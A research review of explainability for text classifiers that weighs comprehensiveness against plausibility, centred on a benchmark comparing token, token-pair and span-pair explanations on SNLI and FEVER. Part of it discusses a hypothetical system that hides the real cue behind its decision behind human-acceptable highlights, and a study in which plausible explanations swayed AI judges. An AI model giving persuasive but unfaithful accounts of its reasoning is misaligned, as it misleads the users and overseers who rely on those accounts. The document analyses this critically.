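Zhou and Shah built a ranking one token at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tested this method on sentences from film reviews and averaged comprehensiveness over every possible number of deleted words. Their ranking scored 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for approximate Shapley values and 0.509 for removing each word alone. Their method also took slightly less time than LIME.

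Both searches optimise the kind of score used to evaluate them, so we would expect them to score higher. The size of the gap is more informative, because it is a lower bound on how much more comprehensive explanations can be than those chosen by ordinary token scores. Both searches also choose individual tokens, so these gains come from testing tokens in combination and don't require spans.

### The ceiling that the model sets

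A better search for explanations can't help if the model relies on something that people would never cite. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) argue that a faithful explanation is plausible when the model works in a way that makes sense to people, and must look implausible when it doesn't. They demonstrate this with untrained image classifiers. They altered each image too slightly for people to notice, choosing changes that moved the network towards the correct label. One network's accuracy rose from 0.1% to almost 100%. An explanation that outlined the object in the picture would misdescribe this network, however sensible it looked. Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch with human expectations should count against the model, since explanations are partly meant to reveal such mismatches.

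Another of their examples is less convincing. They changed a simple classifier of handwritten digits so that the pixel in the top left corner had the highest attribution for every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of images in which the top-scoring pixel fell within the box around the digit dropped from 100% to zero. But the change raised the scores of all ten digits by the same amount, which leaves the usual class probabilities unchanged. Deleting the pixel would therefore give a comprehensiveness of zero, so by that measure the pixel isn't a reason for the prediction.

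For text, the ceiling is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model relies on m tokens that nobody would cite, and that people cite h other tokens, which have no effect on the model. A highlight of the model's m tokens is as comprehensive as possible but has an F1 of zero. A highlight of the people's h tokens has an F1 of 1 and a comprehensiveness of zero. A highlight of both sets contains h + m tokens, of which h match, so

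token F1 = 2h / ((h + m) + h) = 2h / (2h + m)

and it keeps the full comprehensiveness. With h = 4 and m = 1, the options are as follows.

| Highlight | Tokens | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's cue | 1 | Full | 0 |
| The words people cite | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The cue and three of the words people cite | 4 | Full | 0.75 |
| The cue and all the words people cite | 5 | Full | 0.89 |

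The ceiling therefore applies to highlights that contain only what the model used. A highlight padded with other words can exceed it. Even if the model relies on as many words as people cite and the two sets don't overlap, a highlight containing both sets has an F1 of 0.67.

Such a highlight can easily mislead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a reviewer who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The model classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. If annotators marked "disappointed" and "it's so short", a highlight of those four words plus "Iran" would get the 0.89 in the table, even though the four words played no part in the prediction. A reader would probably conclude that the label reflects the complaint about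 the film's length and take "Iran" for a mention of the topic.

None of the usual scores detects this. Deleting words that have no effect doesn't lower comprehensiveness, and sufficiency is perfect because the highlight still contains the real cue. The padding even raises F1. Deleting the highlighted words one at a time would reveal the padding here, but the synonym example shows that this test can also make a redundant cue look like padding.

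### Whether explanations should aim to be plausible

In Jacovi and Goldberg's own version of the example, one component selects some words and a second predicts the label from those words alone. The first component has learned to imitate human highlights, and people tend not to give "Iran" as a reason because it would look prejudiced. So it may choose a negative label because of "Iran" but send only "disappointed" to the second component. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. Researchers often call highlights from such systems faithful because the second component reads nothing else, but this highlight leaves out the reason for the decision.

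Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical problem. People give explanations for various purposes, such as teaching or justifying their actions, but someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be convinced that it was right. A system designed to convince works against that interest. When the prediction is wrong, a convincing explanation makes what could have been an innocent mistake closer to a lie. In their view, an explanation should let users understand the steps that led to a decision and judge for themselves whether those steps are sensible.

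*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training large language models on human ratings optimises their explanations of their own answers for plausibility, because it rewards whatever seems coherent to the rater. It also accepts that plausible explanations are desirable when someone is using a model to learn a subject, since the learner has to be able to follow them.

*ExSum* partly defends plausibility. If two explanations are equally correct, the one that better fits people's expectations may be preferable because it is easier to understand. On this view, plausibility can't make up for a loss of correctness. *ExSum* adds that an explanation can improve understanding by correcting expectations, for example by showing users that punctuation affects a prediction.

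Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, reply directly to Jacovi and Goldberg. They train the model on the words that people cite, hoping that it will rely on those words and that an ordinary explanation method will then show this. Because they don't adjust the explanation method, this answers the charge of designing an explainer to persuade. It also raises the limit on how plausible a comprehensive explanation can be, but it doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of the original model.

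Part of the disagreement is about the word "plausible". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines plausibility as persuasiveness and understandability together, but a highlight can become easier to read without becoming more persuasive. For example, extending a highlight from "sleeping" to "is sleeping" improves the phrasing but suggests no new reason for the prediction. Adding "disappointed" to "Iran" does suggest a new reason, but one that the model didn't use.

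Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some accuracy to suit its readers. By this definition, even simplification is persuasive, such as cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 to make it readable. Herman suggests building the descriptive explanation first and adapting it for readers in a separate step, so that researchers can control how much accuracy they give up. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar approach for prose, in which a language model puts a faithful but technical explanation into everyday words and a further check catches any causes it left out or invented.

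Such checks matter even when nobody intends to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI models that judge answers to questions about images. Both plain explanations and explanations written to persuade made these judges reject fewer answers. The plain ones lowered one measure of rejection by an average of 12.7 percentage points. People may react differently from these models.

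## A benchmark comparing tokens, token pairs and span pairs

The definitions allow one highlight to be both comprehensive and plausible, so finding out whether existing explanations face a trade-off requires measurement. The most direct measurements come from the benchmark that Sun and colleagues presented in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They knew of no earlier study that had scored token attributions, token pairs and span pairs within one framework.

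The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BERT-base and BART-base, on each of two datasets, SNLI and FEVER. BERT has 12 encoder layers, which read the text, while BART has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, which can also generate text. All four resulting classifiers work well, with F1 scores of about 85 to 89 on the test data. For each classifier, the researchers used Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients in turn to produce all three types of explanation, giving 12 cases. In each case, they compared the three types on faithfulness, agreement with human highlights, simulatability and complexity.

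### The matched token budget

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found that longer highlights generally scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even when the highlights were random. This matters when comparing explanation types because the top-ranked item is one token in a token attribution, two in a token-pair explanation, and usually more in a span-pair explanation.

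Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct tokens in the k highest-scoring span pairs for an input, then go down each of the token and token-pair rankings until they have the same number of tokens. They use the top three span pairs to measure faithfulness and the top one to measure simulatability.

In the example of the sleeping and running man, suppose that the top span pair is "is sleeping" with "is running", which has four tokens. The token attribution then gets its four best tokens, "sleeping", "running", "bench" and "park". The two best token pairs, "sleeping" with "running" and "bench" with "park", contain the same four tokens. Token pairs can't always match the budget exactly. With a budget of three tokens, one pair would be one token short, and adding the second would go one over.

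The token counts are also matched less closely than they appear to be when the score averages over several highlight sizes. The paper's formulas equalise the number of tokens for every k, but its appendix describes masking one more token, token pair or span pair at a time until each type reaches the final total. Suppose that three span pairs contain four new tokens each. The span method then masks 4, 8 and 12 tokens, an average of 8, while the token method masks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, an average of 6.5. If the researchers averaged over these steps, the span method had an advantage on comprehensiveness, where it removed more text on average, and on sufficiency, where it kept more.

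Each technique also produces its own spans, so the formula sets a separate budget for each. This is not a problem when comparing tokens with spans from the same Shapley values, but a comparison of Shapley values with integrated gradients may involve different amounts of text. Finally, the budget counts only tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this treats an explanation as a flat set of words and gives no credit for showing which words belong together.

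### Results on comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To measure comprehensiveness, Sun and colleagues replace the highlighted tokens with the model's mask token and count how often the predicted label changes. Token attributions scored highest in 7 of the 12 cases, token pairs in 5, and span pairs in none. If all three types were equally likely to win, span pairs would lose all 12 cases less than 1% of the time. The cases share models and data, so this figure overstates the evidence, but the pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance. The 7 to 5 split between tokens and token pairs is weak evidence about which of them is better.

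Span pairs still did better than randomly chosen text in every case, as did token attributions. Token pairs were less reliable, and those from integrated gradients mostly scored below the random baseline. Token attributions did best with attention weights for BERT and with Shapley values for BART. Integrated gradients were generally the weakest technique for all three types of explanation.

The researchers attribute the low scores of span pairs to the extra context in a span, which often includes tokens that don't contribute to the prediction. With a fixed budget, each of these tokens replaces one that might have mattered, as "is" did in the worked example. They also argue that comprehensiveness isn't always necessary, because people prefer simple explanations with few causes. But the budget already limits how much text an explanation contains, so an explanation can be more comprehensive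 without being longer.

On sufficiency, by contrast, span pairs came first in 7 of 12 cases and token attributions in only 3. The researchers suggest that a coherent phrase gives the model more meaningful information than scattered words. On FEVER, however, span pairs and token pairs had trouble beating random text, while token attributions consistently beat it.

The paper describes the sufficiency score in opposite ways, which makes the result hard to interpret. Its formula gives a highlight 1 if the highlighted text alone preserves the label, so higher should be better, but the chart captions say that lower is better. The appendix describes an average of prediction changes, which fits the captions. Span pairs were the most sufficient in seven cases if the charts show changed predictions, but the least sufficient in those cases if the charts show the formula's score and the researchers treated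 the lowest value as the best. The first reading seems more likely because the captions and the appendix agree. Sun's thesis reprints the paper with the same formula and captions, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

### Results on agreement with human highlights

Agreement is mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. At the token level, the score depends only on which words an explanation ranks highly, not on which words it connects. Each cell gives the results for Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, in that order, followed by the random baseline in brackets.

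| Token level | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 75.5, 77.6, 70.7 (76.3) | 74.9, 79.6, 73.2 (75.0) | 75.6, 78.3, 76.5 (77.0) |
| SNLI, BART | 65.7, 73.7, 70.4 (73.3) | 84.9, 75.9, 86.1 (75.3) | 80.2, 76.3, 82.8 (70.0) |
| FEVER, BERT | 58.1, 56.9, 61.1 (63.1) | 66.9, 67.3, 70.5 (65.9) | 67.0, 68.7, 72.2 (67.5) |
| FEVER, BART | 59.4, 52.2, 57.6 (60.9) | 67.0, 63.4, 71.0 (68.1) | 68.8, 65.3, 70.2 (69.5) |

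Span pairs score highest in eight of the 12 cases, token pairs in four, and token attributions in none. On SNLI with BART, token pairs beat span pairs with both Shapley values and integrated gradients. The random baselines are high throughout. On SNLI with BERT, for example, random spans score 77.0, higher than spans from Shapley values or integrated gradients and 1.3 points lower than those from attention.

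Random text scores this well because the annotators marked so much of each input. Ray Choudhury and colleagues required every part of the hypothesis to have a match in the premise when the label was entailment. They also told annotators not to mark identical words as synonyms, because software would add those matches afterwards. For single words and other short units, the software added 37,109 matches on FEVER, while the annotators marked about 5,800. To the extent that the benchmark's reference includes the automatic matches, an explanation can score well just by finding words that appear in both texts.

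The reference also seems to differ by type of explanation. On SNLI, the human highlights for token attributions come from e-SNLI, while those for token pairs and span pairs come from SpanEx. FEVER has no separate word-level highlights, so Sun and colleagues took the words from SpanEx's token pairs. Annotated spans cover more words than annotated token pairs, so explanations are more likely to match them by chance. This may be why random spans on FEVER score 4 to 9 points higher than random tokens.

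At the interaction level, an explanation has to connect the same parts of the two texts as the annotators did. Token attributions don't connect anything, so only token pairs and span pairs get a score.

| Interaction level | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 29.0, 37.0, 35.1 (23.4) | 30.2, 57.4, 39.4 (33.8) |
| SNLI, BART | 32.4, 35.2, 33.1 (13.8) | 37.4, 47.3, 34.2 (28.3) |
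| FEVER, BERT | 4.0, 10.3, 21.3 (10.2) | 19.9, 28.1, 27.5 (19.3) |
| FEVER, BART | 4.7, 2.6, 10.5 (8.6) | 22.9, 20.7, 18.7 (16.8) |

Here span pairs beat random spans in 11 of 12 cases. The clearest success is attention with BERT on SNLI. The scores are much lower than those for tokens. The researchers take this as a sign that finding the right words is easier than pairing them as people do.

Span pairs also beat token pairs in all 12 cases, by an average of 10.7 points, but random span pairs beat random token pairs by an average of 10.5 points. The two types are therefore about equally good overall relative to chance. Token pairs improve more over their random baseline on SNLI, and span pairs improve more over theirs on FEVER.

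### Results on simulatability and complexity

To measure simulatability, Sun and colleagues train a second model, the agent, to predict the first model's outputs. The agent has the same architecture as the first model and reads the same inputs with explanations added, in both training and testing. Another agent learns the same task without explanations. The score is the difference between the two agents' F1 scores, measured against the first model's predictions instead of the correct labels.

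The researchers add the explanations in two formats. The first puts angle brackets around the highlighted words, with a number for their rank. Both sides of a pair get the same number. The second leaves the text unchanged and lists the highlighted words at the end. The researchers use the brackets for the main results, which avoids repeating text.

The researchers report that span pairs helped the agent most in 9 of 12 cases, but span pairs have the highest printed score in 10. The discrepancy may come from the result for Shapley values with BART on FEVER, where the tokens' gain of 6.7 points is printed in bold as the largest, although span pairs gained 7.2. The researchers emphasise that span pairs raised the agent's F1 by up to 7.9 points, but in the same case token attributions raised it by 8.3, the largest gain in the study.

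The result is weaker but still holds when the words are listed at the end. Span pairs then lead in 8 of 12 cases, including all six for BART but only two of six for BERT. The average gains over the 12 cases are as follows.

| Format | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets in the text | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Words listed at the end | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

An advantage of one or two points in both formats is reasonable evidence that span pairs help another model more. It is less certain that they would help people more, since a person and a fine-tuned copy of BERT may use highlights very differently. The experiment also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much an agent would gain from arbitrary markings. Sun and colleagues consider it safe to show the explanations during the test because highlights add no information to the input. The highlighted words are already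 in the input, but they are chosen by the model whose answer the agent has to guess, so the agent could learn that certain patterns of highlighting go with certain labels.

Complexity depends only on the importance scores. If aᵢ is the score of item i, where an item is a token, a token pair or a span pair, then

P(i) = |aᵢ| / Σ |aⱼ|

complexity = −Σ P(i) × ln P(i)

This measure is the entropy of the scores, and lower is better. Two items with equal scores have an entropy of 0.69, while two items that split the total 90 to 10 have an entropy of 0.33. Longer lists can have higher entropy, so the researchers use the same number of items for each type, again set by the number of span pairs. Evenly spread scores would give an average entropy of 2.62 for BERT on SNLI, which corresponds to about 14 items.

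Span pairs had the lowest complexity in six cases, tokens in four, and token pairs in one; span pairs and tokens tied in the remaining case. The lowest value was 1.11, for attention-based span pairs with BERT on SNLI, where random scores gave 2.19. Token pairs were more complex than random scores in eight of the 12 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that tokens and span pairs may be easier to understand than token pairs. This is plausible as a claim about the scores, but the measure ignores how much text each item contains, so a list of 14 span pairs can have the same entropy as a list of 14 tokens and still take longer to read.

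### How strong the evidence for a trade-off is

Sun and colleagues infer a trade-off from two patterns, suggesting that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users. Span pairs are less comprehensive than token attributions but agree better with human highlights. Shapley values do well on comprehensiveness, but token pairs and span pairs based on them have the lowest interaction-level agreement.

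Over the 12 cases, span pairs average 73.5 at the token level and token attributions average 64.9. Of this 8.6-point gap, 2.6 points come from random spans scoring higher than random tokens, 2.5 from span pairs scoring higher than random spans, and 3.5 from token attributions scoring lower than random tokens. The next table gives the average distance from the random baseline for each model and dataset.

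| Points above or below random | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | −1.7 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| SNLI, BART | −3.4 | +7.0 | +9.7 |
| FEVER, BERT | −4.4 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| FEVER, BART | −4.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Nearly all of the span pairs' success comes from BART on SNLI. In the other nine cases, they beat random spans by an average of 0.1 points. The BART result is also partly due to an unusually low baseline, since random spans score 70.0 with BART but 77.0 with BERT on the same annotated inputs. Subtracting a baseline is a crude correction, because the same gain is harder to achieve from 77 than from 60. Still, these figures don't support the general claim that Louvain spans pick out the words that people mark.

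The results for token attributions are better evidence of a conflict. Token attributions are most often the most comprehensive type, but their plausibility falls below the random baseline in 10 of 12 cases, so they tend to select words that people mark less often than chance would predict. Sun and colleagues note that explanations sometimes emphasise prepositions and other words with little meaning, and they leave open whether the models or the explanation methods are responsible. No faithful method can avoid such words if the models really use them, but if the methods overrate them, a better method could improve both comprehensiveness and plausibility.

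Token pairs don't fit the proposed trade-off well. Their average agreement at the token level is 73.4, almost the same as for span pairs, yet they were the most comprehensive type in five cases and span pairs in none. The researchers attribute the spans' agreement with people to semantic coherence. Isolated word pairs lack that coherence, so it can't explain much of the advantage both pair types have over token attributions. A more likely reason is that both types represent relations between the two texts, which the SpanEx annotators were also looking for.

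Token pairs also show the conflict to some extent. Integrated gradients gave them their highest token-level agreement for three of the four combinations of model and dataset, but with the same technique they usually scored below random on comprehensiveness. This supports the researchers' view more directly than the comparison between tokens and spans, because only the technique changes, not the type of explanation.

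The pattern with Shapley values is less consistent. For BERT, they give the lowest interaction-level agreement on both datasets, for both token pairs and span pairs. For BART, this is true in only one of four comparisons, and on FEVER span pairs get their best result with Shapley values. Attention weights are a counterexample, because they are among the better techniques for comprehensiveness and also give span pairs the highest interaction-level agreement in three of the four combinations. The techniques may also have had different token budgets, which adds further doubt.

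The benchmark also includes no user study, so agreement with annotators is its only evidence about plausibility. Sun and colleagues argue that a user study isn't needed at this stage because agreement already ensures plausible explanations. The ratings that Banerjee and colleagues collected show that agreement is too rough a proxy to support that assumption, especially when agreement differs by only a few points.

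### Whether Louvain or spans are to blame

Every span pair in the benchmark comes from the Louvain algorithm, so the low comprehensiveness could be due to spans themselves or to the way Louvain forms them. Sun and colleagues mention this possibility among their limitations. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations because they include no other kind of span.

As a partial test, Ray Choudhury and colleagues compared the effect of deleting human-annotated spans with that of deleting random phrases whose number and length followed the same distribution. The next table gives the average drop in probability per deleted token on SNLI, for the longer, high-level spans and only the relations that matter most for each label.

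| Predicted relation between the texts | Human spans | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (antonyms) | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| Neutral (hypothesis more specific) | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Entailment (premise more specific) | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Entailment (synonyms) | 0.029 | 0.042 |

For contradictions and neutral pairs, spans that people chose were about twice as comprehensive per token as random phrases, so a phrase can be both a sensible reason and important to the model. The researchers also found that pairs had a larger effect when more annotators had marked them. If plausibility and comprehensiveness generally conflicted, we would expect the opposite. For entailment, however, human spans did worse than random phrases, and on FEVER the high-level spans mostly did too. The researchers again suspect that extra words are the cause.

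On comprehensiveness, the Louvain pairs in that study scored below even random phrases, so the algorithm missed the influential spans in data where people found some. However, the random phrases may have been longer than the Louvain spans, which would have favored them. In the later benchmark, which used a matched budget, Louvain spans always beat random text. Their weakness is therefore relative to individual tokens and token pairs, and it probably comes partly from including whole phrases.

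A cleaner comparison would use one set of token scores and vary only whether the highlighted tokens have to be adjacent. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a simple way to do this. One highlight is the k highest-scoring tokens, and the other is the run of k adjacent tokens with the highest total score. A new classifier then learns to predict the label from the highlighted text alone. This is closer to a test of sufficiency than of comprehensiveness, but it does not involve Louvain.

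*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) ran this comparison and found that requiring adjacent tokens made most attribution methods worse. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier's F1 fell from 87.9 to 83.2 when the scores came from attention weights multiplied by their gradients. With integrated gradients, it rose from 59.7 to 82.5, probably because the method ranked individual words poorly but still gave higher scores to the right part of the review, so a continuous passage recovered the useful words nearby. Requiring spans can therefore hurt when the token scores are good and help when they are noisy.

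For this benchmark, the finding suggests that the comparison between explanation types depends on the quality of the underlying scores. It doesn't measure how much comprehensiveness Louvain loses, because a highlight can be enough for a new classifier and still leave plenty of other evidence in the text. Measuring the loss would require comparing Louvain's spans with spans from another method, such as a parser or the adjacent-token rule, using the same scores and budget.

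### Small models and masked inputs

BERT-base and BART-base are small by current standards. Sun and colleagues chose them because Shapley values take a lot of computation and because attention weights and gradients require access to a model's internals. Results differ considerably even between the two. On SNLI, span pairs do no better than random spans with BERT but almost 10 points better with BART, so we have little basis for predicting how a much larger model would behave.

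An earlier result suggests that comprehensiveness and agreement may conflict less in stronger models. Carton and colleagues measured how comprehensive human highlights were for models of different strength. The highlights scored very low for logistic regression and random forests, and higher for RoBERTa, a more accurate language model related to BERT. Better models may rely more on the words that people highlight. But in five of six datasets, the same highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simpler models, so RoBERTa also needed more of the surrounding text.

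Attribution methods may become less reliable when models and inputs change. A later study in Sun's thesis tested whether token attributions could identify which part of a supplied context five language models had used in their answers. Gradient-based methods helped little, and all the methods became less accurate as the context grew longer. The benchmark doesn't test for this loss of accuracy, because SNLI's inputs are short and FEVER's are only moderately long.

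The benchmark covers only SNLI and FEVER because they were the only datasets with human annotations of related spans, which it needs to measure agreement. Both involve comparing two texts, where connecting words across the texts is especially useful. The advantage of pairs over token attributions might disappear in a task with a single text, such as classifying a film review.

Masking preserves the input's length and the position of every remaining word, but it adds some uncertainty to the faithfulness results because the classifiers were trained on complete sentences. In the sufficiency test, their input is a few words among many mask tokens. A short phrase may then be easier for them to process than the same number of scattered words, even if the phrase played no special role in the original prediction. This could help explain why span pairs came first on sufficiency and last on comprehensiveness.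 If the effects of tokens simply added up, the two scores would rank highlights in the same order.

Counting label changes may also fail to separate good highlights from poor ones, because a classifier must output a label even when every informative word is masked. If it defaults to "neutral", an input it already labelled neutral may keep that label whichever words are removed, so both highlights score zero. The count of wins could then reflect only how the three types perform on inputs with other labels. Measuring the drop in probability separately for each label would show whether this happened.

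## Studies of token rankings and human highlights

A trade-off between tokens and spans doesn't show whether comprehensiveness and plausibility conflict in general. Before 2025, most research on this question either compared token attributions with one another or tested the words that people mark, but not both. It mainly used small models such as BERT and RoBERTa, though later studies have repeated some of the tests on larger models.

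### Token methods compared with GPT-4

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, argue that an explanation can have both properties. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: judging whether a snippet of a film review is positive (SST-2), identifying what a user wants from a voice assistant (SNIPS), and identifying the topic of an online post (20Newsgroups). They then compared six token attribution methods. Instead of using human experts, they gave GPT-4 each text with its label and asked it to rank the words by their contribution to that label. For the longer 20Newsgroups texts, GPT-4 listed only the most influential words.

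The next table gives results for 20Newsgroups. Both scores follow ERASER's convention, with padding in place of the removed words.

| | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: sufficiency | RoBERTa: comprehensiveness | RoBERTa: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4's choice of words | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
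| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers, yet the words it chose scored higher on comprehensiveness than those chosen by any gradient or attention method. Words that look sensible to a reader can therefore strongly affect a model's prediction. But the words chosen using Shapley values scored 0.30 higher than GPT-4's on BERT, so the most sensible words weren't the most comprehensive. The size of that gap is uncertain because longer highlights tend to score higher, and Lu and Ma don't report how many words each highlight contained.

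On SST-2 and SNIPS, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, although the full rankings correlated only weakly. Lu and Ma take this overlap as a sign that explanation methods could be both comprehensive and plausible. But the texts are so short that much of the overlap would be expected by chance. The SST-2 texts for BERT averaged 7.4 words, and at that length two random choices of four words would share about 54%. The expected overlap is about the same for SNIPS, and 45% for RoBERTa's slightly longer SST-2 texts.

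The weak correlation may also mean little, because GPT-4 had to rank every word, including those irrelevant to the label. For the voice command "find an album called just call me stupid", its ranking began with "find", "album", "called", "just" and "call", which is their order in the sentence, with "an" left out.

The texts are short partly because Lu and Ma kept only those in which the tokenizer split no words, leaving 78 to 194 texts for each model and dataset. They checked GPT-4's rankings against one researcher's and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.86, but only on SST-2 and SNIPS. A single ranking also doesn't show the kind of disagreement that Muscato and colleagues found among annotators. GPT-4 is a language model, so it may share some of BERT's learned associations and agree with BERT's explanations more than a person would.

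Later work supports the good results for Shapley values and LIME. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LIME and two Shapley methods beat random rankings and single-word removal on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in a newer model. In a medical triage task, the model was so confident that removing any one word lowered its probability by less than 0.01, and single-word removal ranked filler words highly. The methods that remove words in combination ranked the three main signs of a stroke first, so in this case the more faithful methods also gave the more sensible explanation.

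### How comprehensive human highlights are

Carton and colleagues reverse the test by starting with human highlights, which agree with the annotators by definition, and measuring their comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If plausibility and comprehensiveness inherently conflicted, these highlights should score badly. The researchers used six datasets, three for classifying a single text and three for comparing a text with a claim or question.

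For RoBERTa, the average comprehensiveness of the human highlights ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. e-SNLI scored highest, and a set of long film reviews came second, even though its annotators were not told to mark all the evidence.

These scores are hard to interpret because they depend on what the model predicts when it has no text at all. The classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia predicts "no attack" for an empty comment. Deleting words from a polite comment therefore barely changes the prediction, and even an empty highlight looks sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the "null difference", N, which is the drop in the label's probability when the whole text is removed. In ERASER's convention, their correction amounts to

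normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

normalised sufficiency = sufficiency / N

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example of the sleeping and running man, masking everything lowers the probability by 0.75. The top-scored tokens, with a comprehensiveness of 0.73, account for 97% of that drop, and the two verb phrases, with 0.55, account for 73%.

The correction doesn't change which of two highlights is better for a given input, because N is the same for both, but it can change comparisons between labels. On FEVER, human highlights seemed much more comprehensive when the evidence refuted a claim than when it supported one. The difference largely disappeared after normalisation, so it came from the model's default prediction. On e-SNLI, the model had a strong bias towards "neutral" even though the three labels were equally common. This makes it more likely that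 a similar default affected the benchmark's counts of changed labels on SNLI.

Normalisation has its own weakness when N is small. The logistic regression model for short film reviews often gave its chosen label a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, so removing the text could not lower that probability much, and the human highlights received very high normalised scores.

Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the human highlights to see how quickly the scores fell. In the single-text tasks, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast. This suggests that the highlighted words are redundant, because either the words still highlighted or the ones returned to the rest of the text can be enough for the same prediction. On e-SNLI, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness fell slowly, which suggests that the prediction depends on the words in combination. For instance, a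 contradiction between "sleeping" and "running" disappears if either word is missing. This is a reason to score words in groups when a task compares two texts.

We can't tell from a comprehensiveness of 0.3 to 0.5 whether people chose worse words than an explanation method would have. To find out, we need to compare highlights of the same length from both. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues made this comparison in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024), using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They masked as many words as the annotators had marked and counted how often the predicted label changed. The next table averages the results over the three fine-tuned models. The second column uses whichever of three attribution methods (attention weights, gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input) did best for each model.

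| Predictions changed (%) | Human highlights | Best attribution method | Random words | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 50.3 | 47.6 | 27.3 | 69.1 |
| FEVER | 17.0 | 12.9 | 6.9 | 24.0 |
| Medical biographies | 18.9 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 76.9 |

Human highlights did at least as well as the best attribution method in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Each test used only about 100 to 300 texts, so some of the differences could be due to chance, but human highlights were clearly not at a disadvantage. This is stronger evidence against an inherent conflict between comprehensiveness and plausibility than Lu and Ma's overlap figures. However, Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test Shapley values or LIME, the most comprehensive methods in Lu and Ma's study, so a better method might still beat human highlights.

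In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) also found human highlights more faithful overall than gradient-based attributions on film reviews and news articles about forced labour. But they ranked the human-marked words by testing which had the largest effect on the model, which gave the highlights an advantage over the attributions.

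The sufficiency of human highlights is harder to interpret. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured it on six datasets with four small models. Models were usually more accurate on the examples where the probability of the correct label dropped most when they were given only the highlight. The researchers had expected the opposite. They conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the surrounding text more than how informative the highlight is. Part of the pattern may arise because a model that gets an example wrong already gives the correct label a low probability, which leaves little room for a drop.

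### Agreement on phrases

If human highlights can be comprehensive, why do token attributions so often miss them? In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked at which kinds of words different methods select. They applied six methods to one e-SNLI classifier, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (a Shapley method), plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of the two gradient methods multiplied by the input.

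In three of the methods, including integrated gradients, punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens. The classifier is unlikely to rely on full stops, since nearly every example has two, whatever its label. The top tokens from LIME, Partition SHAP and plain gradients were closer in word type to those people marked. Methods also differed within two-word noun phrases such as "the ships". In a sample of these, plain gradients picked the noun 99% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases gradients multiplied by the input picked "the". Since the classifier was the same throughout, these differences come from the methods. Sun and colleagues left open whether models or methods caused highlights on words with little meaning, and this result suggests that the methods are at least partly responsible.

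If one method highlights "the" and another highlights "ships", they disagree about tokens but agree about the phrase "the ships". To measure agreement about phrases, Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each text into short, non-overlapping phrases. They counted a phrase as highlighted if the method highlighted at least one of its tokens. Their texts averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases, so many phrases were single words.

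They also let the number of highlighted tokens vary with the input, using a rule from *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023). The rule highlights peaks in the row of token scores, which are tokens that score higher than their neighbours and above the average for the text. If five tokens score 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.34, and the rule highlights the second and fifth tokens. The third scores higher than the fifth but belongs to the same peak as the second. Choosing the two highest scores would have highlighted the second and third tokens and missed the fifth. The rule highlighted between 4.5 and 7.3 tokens on average, depending on the method, while annotators marked about four.

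For two methods, the agreement score is

agreement = ½ × (1 + shared / total)

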